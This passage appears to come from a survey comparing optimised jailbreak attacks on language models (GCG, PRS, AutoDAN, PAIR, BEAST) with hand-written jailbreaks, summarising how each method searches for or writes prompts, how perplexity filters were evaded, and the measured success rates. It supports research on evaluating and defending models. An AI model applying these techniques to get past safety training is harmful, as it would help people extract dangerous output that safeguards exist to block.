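Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that earlier evaluation methods rated jailbreaks as significantly more effective than human judges did. One reason is that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so a prompt can remove the refusal and still leave the attacker with a poor answer. Their benchmark measures how much useful information an answer gives.

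Optimised suffixes may reduce a model's accuracy less than hand-written jailbreaks do, at least on some models. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, added their strongest GCG suffix to ordinary multiple-choice questions from six tests. On Llama 3 8B, accuracy never fell by more than 2.5 percentage points. On Llama 2 7B, it fell from 73.9% to 57.2% on one science test but by less than 5 points on each of the others.

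Choosing between listed answers is much easier than writing a long set of instructions, so we can learn little from these results about the quality of harmful answers. The hand-labelled answers in *AdvPrefix* showed that GCG also often produces incomplete or off-topic answers. Success rates for both kinds of attack are therefore probably too high unless the judge checks that the answer is useful.

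### Mixed and model-written attacks

Many attacks combine human writing with automatic search. In PRS, which Andriushchenko and colleagues developed, a person writes a template with a place for the request, and a program then searches for a suffix to add after the request. The program changes tokens at random and keeps the changes that lower the loss. It needs the probabilities of the target tokens but no gradient. The template already makes compliance more likely, so the search starts from a lower loss than it would with a plain request.

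AutoDAN also starts from human work, because the first prompts it evolves are hand-written jailbreaks.

PAIR instead uses a language model to rewrite the request and send it to the model under attack. A judge scores the answer, and the attacking model uses the answer and the score to write its next attempt. A person writing jailbreaks by hand works in much the same way, but without the score. PAIR produces readable prompts and needs only the outputs of the model under attack. It doesn't use the target-opening loss, but it depends on the judge. Mazeika and colleagues warn that some methods of this kind have used the same judge to guide the attack and to measure its success.

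*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) observed 92 people with different levels of expertise as they wrote jailbreaks, and used the findings to build a prototype that generates jailbreak prompts automatically.

People can also improve an optimised attack after the search has finished. Zou and colleagues took the requests on which their suffixes had failed with GPT-3.5 and gave one team member 30 seconds to reword each. Simple changes of wording worked on nearly all of them. If these were the 13.4% of requests on which all four suffixes had failed, there were about 52 of them, and the rewording took less than half an hour in total.

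The team member changed only the readable part of the prompt and apparently kept the suffix. Zou and colleagues didn't try the reworded requests without it, so the result is not clearly a victory for the human writer, though it is sometimes read as one. It does show that a little human effort can add a lot to an optimised suffix, and that the search couldn't find some easy improvements because it was not allowed to change the request itself. Zou and colleagues also got Claude 2 to comply by playing a word game with it before using the suffix. Without the game, transfer to Claude 2 had almost always failed.

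### Five attacks under one limit

Gibberish suffixes and readable prompts are hard to compare fairly, because a filter can block the gibberish much more easily. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) therefore set the same limit on how improbable each attack's text could be. They also estimated how much computation each attack used.

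To set the limit, the researchers counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a collection of about a trillion tokens, and used the counts to estimate the probability of each token given the one before it. They rejected a prompt if any stretch of eight tokens had a perplexity above 38,276, which corresponds to an average probability of about one in 38,000 per token. This limit is lenient enough that 99.9% of ordinary text passes, but it stopped nearly all prompts from the original versions of GCG and PRS.

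They then adapted each attack to stay within the limit and tested it on ten open-weight models, using 300 HarmBench requests. Every model had instructions from its operator to behave safely. The table gives the average success rates over the ten models, then the results for two of them under the limit.

| Attack | How it writes the prompt | No limit | With limit | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
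| PRS | human template and searched suffix | 89% | 82% | 63% | 95% |
| GCG | searched suffix | 28% | 24% | 24% | 60% |
| AutoDAN | evolved from human prompts | 22% | 19% | 0% | 55% |
| PAIR | language model | 13% | 13% | 2% | 17% |
| BEAST | search that favours fluent text | 10% | 10% | 5% | 32% |

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that attacks which search over tokens clearly outperform those in which a language model writes the prompt, even when the prompts from both must look like ordinary text. They report that PRS had the highest success rate for a given amount of computation, but the attacks stop at different points, so they did not all use the same amount.

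The comparison includes no purely hand-written prompts, so it can't settle whether search outperforms people. PRS, by far the strongest attack, relies on a human template, and the researchers didn't test that template without its suffix. GCG, which has no template, did only slightly better than AutoDAN on average and worse on four of the ten models. PAIR may have done badly partly because the researchers used Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, to write its prompts. Mazeika and colleagues made the same choice to save money, and they acknowledge that it can make an attack less effective.

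Some of the lowest rates may also reflect judging errors. Two of the researchers labelled 2,000 answers by hand without knowing which attack had produced them. Compared with their labels, the judge in the main experiment wrongly counted 4% of the harmless answers as harmful and missed 18% of the harmful ones. A measured success rate of 2% or 3% is therefore hard to distinguish from zero, but the difference between 82% and 24% is far too large for judging errors to explain.

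The target-opening loss was also a poor guide on Gemma 7B. PRS made the target tokens likely fairly quickly, but the model often refused immediately after producing them, a problem the human template had not solved. PRS succeeded 45% of the time on this model, its lowest rate on any model.

Filtering prompts for readability also has drawbacks for defenders. The filter rejected one of the 300 English requests, but 29% of their German translations and 69% of the Finnish ones. A stricter limit kept PRS at or below about 25% on Llama 2 7B, but it was set at a level that blocks one ordinary text in twenty.

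### Do optimised attacks succeed more often?

Direct comparisons between optimised attacks and hand-written jailbreaks give less clear-cut results than many papers suggest. Najmuldeen and Mousavi, for example, write that optimised attacks often achieve higher success rates than manually designed ones, but their own experiments include only GCG.

The claim that optimised attacks beat hand-written ones is well supported when the attacker has the model's weights and its developers trained it against human attacks. GCG did better than fixed templates on Llama 2, and adding a search to a human template produced the strongest attack in Boreiko and colleagues' tests. The claim is poorly supported for closed models. On GPT-4 in 2023, good hand-written prompts did much better than transferred suffixes. Plain GCG can do badly even with full access. When Najmuldeen and Mousavi ran it on Llama 3 8B,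 it succeeded on 28% of requests, though they ran it for only 150 steps.

Yang and colleagues observe that some manually designed attacks transfer well between models, although gradient-based searches find few prompts like them. Their example is the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which they also list among the optimised attacks. Because this attack combines a human template with a searched suffix, it is evidence for the value of the template, but not for hand-written prompts alone. Yang and colleagues' own experiments also support the value of the template, because most of their improvement in transfer came from stating the desired opening in plain words.

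None of these comparisons tests a skilled person and a search program on the same model and requests with comparable budgets. Such a test would be difficult to design because there is no obvious way to equate an hour of a person's time with an hour of computation. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GCG takes about 20 minutes per request on a 7-billion-parameter model, so the 400 text requests in HarmBench would take about 133 hours on one processor. A role-play prompt may take a person weeks to refine, but it can then be pasted around any request without further work.

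A developer can test a defence with both loss minimisation and hand-written jailbreaks, as *The Attacker Moves Second* did. A developer who uses only one will miss the weaknesses that only the other can find. Models trained against just one kind of attack have remained vulnerable to the other.

The target-opening loss doesn't work as a common measure either. A researcher can calculate it for a hand-written prompt on any open model, but a prompt that works by creating a scenario may lead the model to comply in words quite different from the target opening. This is probably why AutoDAN had a high loss but also a high success rate on Gemma 3. Ranking prompts by loss would therefore favour those that a search had optimised for low loss.

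The following table compares the two approaches using results from particular models, most of them released in 2023 or 2024.

| | Hand-written jailbreaks | Optimised suffixes (GCG) |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Chat access only. At least one of 28 attacks worked on every one of 32 requests to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 (Wei and colleagues). | Weights and gradients, or transfer from an open model, which reached at most 2.1% on Claude 2 (Zou and colleagues). |
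| Labour | Very uneven. Most accounts posted one prompt, but 28 worked on theirs for over 100 days (Shen and colleagues). | Little human work after setting up, but about 20 minutes of computation per request (Mazeika and colleagues). |
| Readability | Readable, and close in meaning to ordinary role-play prompts, which makes them hard to filter (Shen and colleagues). | Usually gibberish. A lenient filter stopped nearly all of it, but adapted suffixes still succeeded on 24% of requests (Boreiko and colleagues). |
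| Repeatability | The same text can be reused, but one ChatGPT update cut 71% of prompts to below 10% (Shen and colleagues). | Runs differ widely. Three on Llama 3 averaged 31.5%, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points (Yang and colleagues). |
| Transfer | Five prompts exceeded 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (Shen and colleagues), but the best role-play prompt fell from 75% on GPT-4 to zero on Claude (Wei and colleagues). | Suffixes from Llama 3 averaged 18.4% on seven other models (Yang and colleagues). |
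| Measurability | No number shows progress before the first success. The researchers labelled about 5,500 answers by hand (Wei and colleagues). | The loss gives the exact probability of the opening, but in *AdvPrefix* over 80% of attacks with a low loss still failed. |
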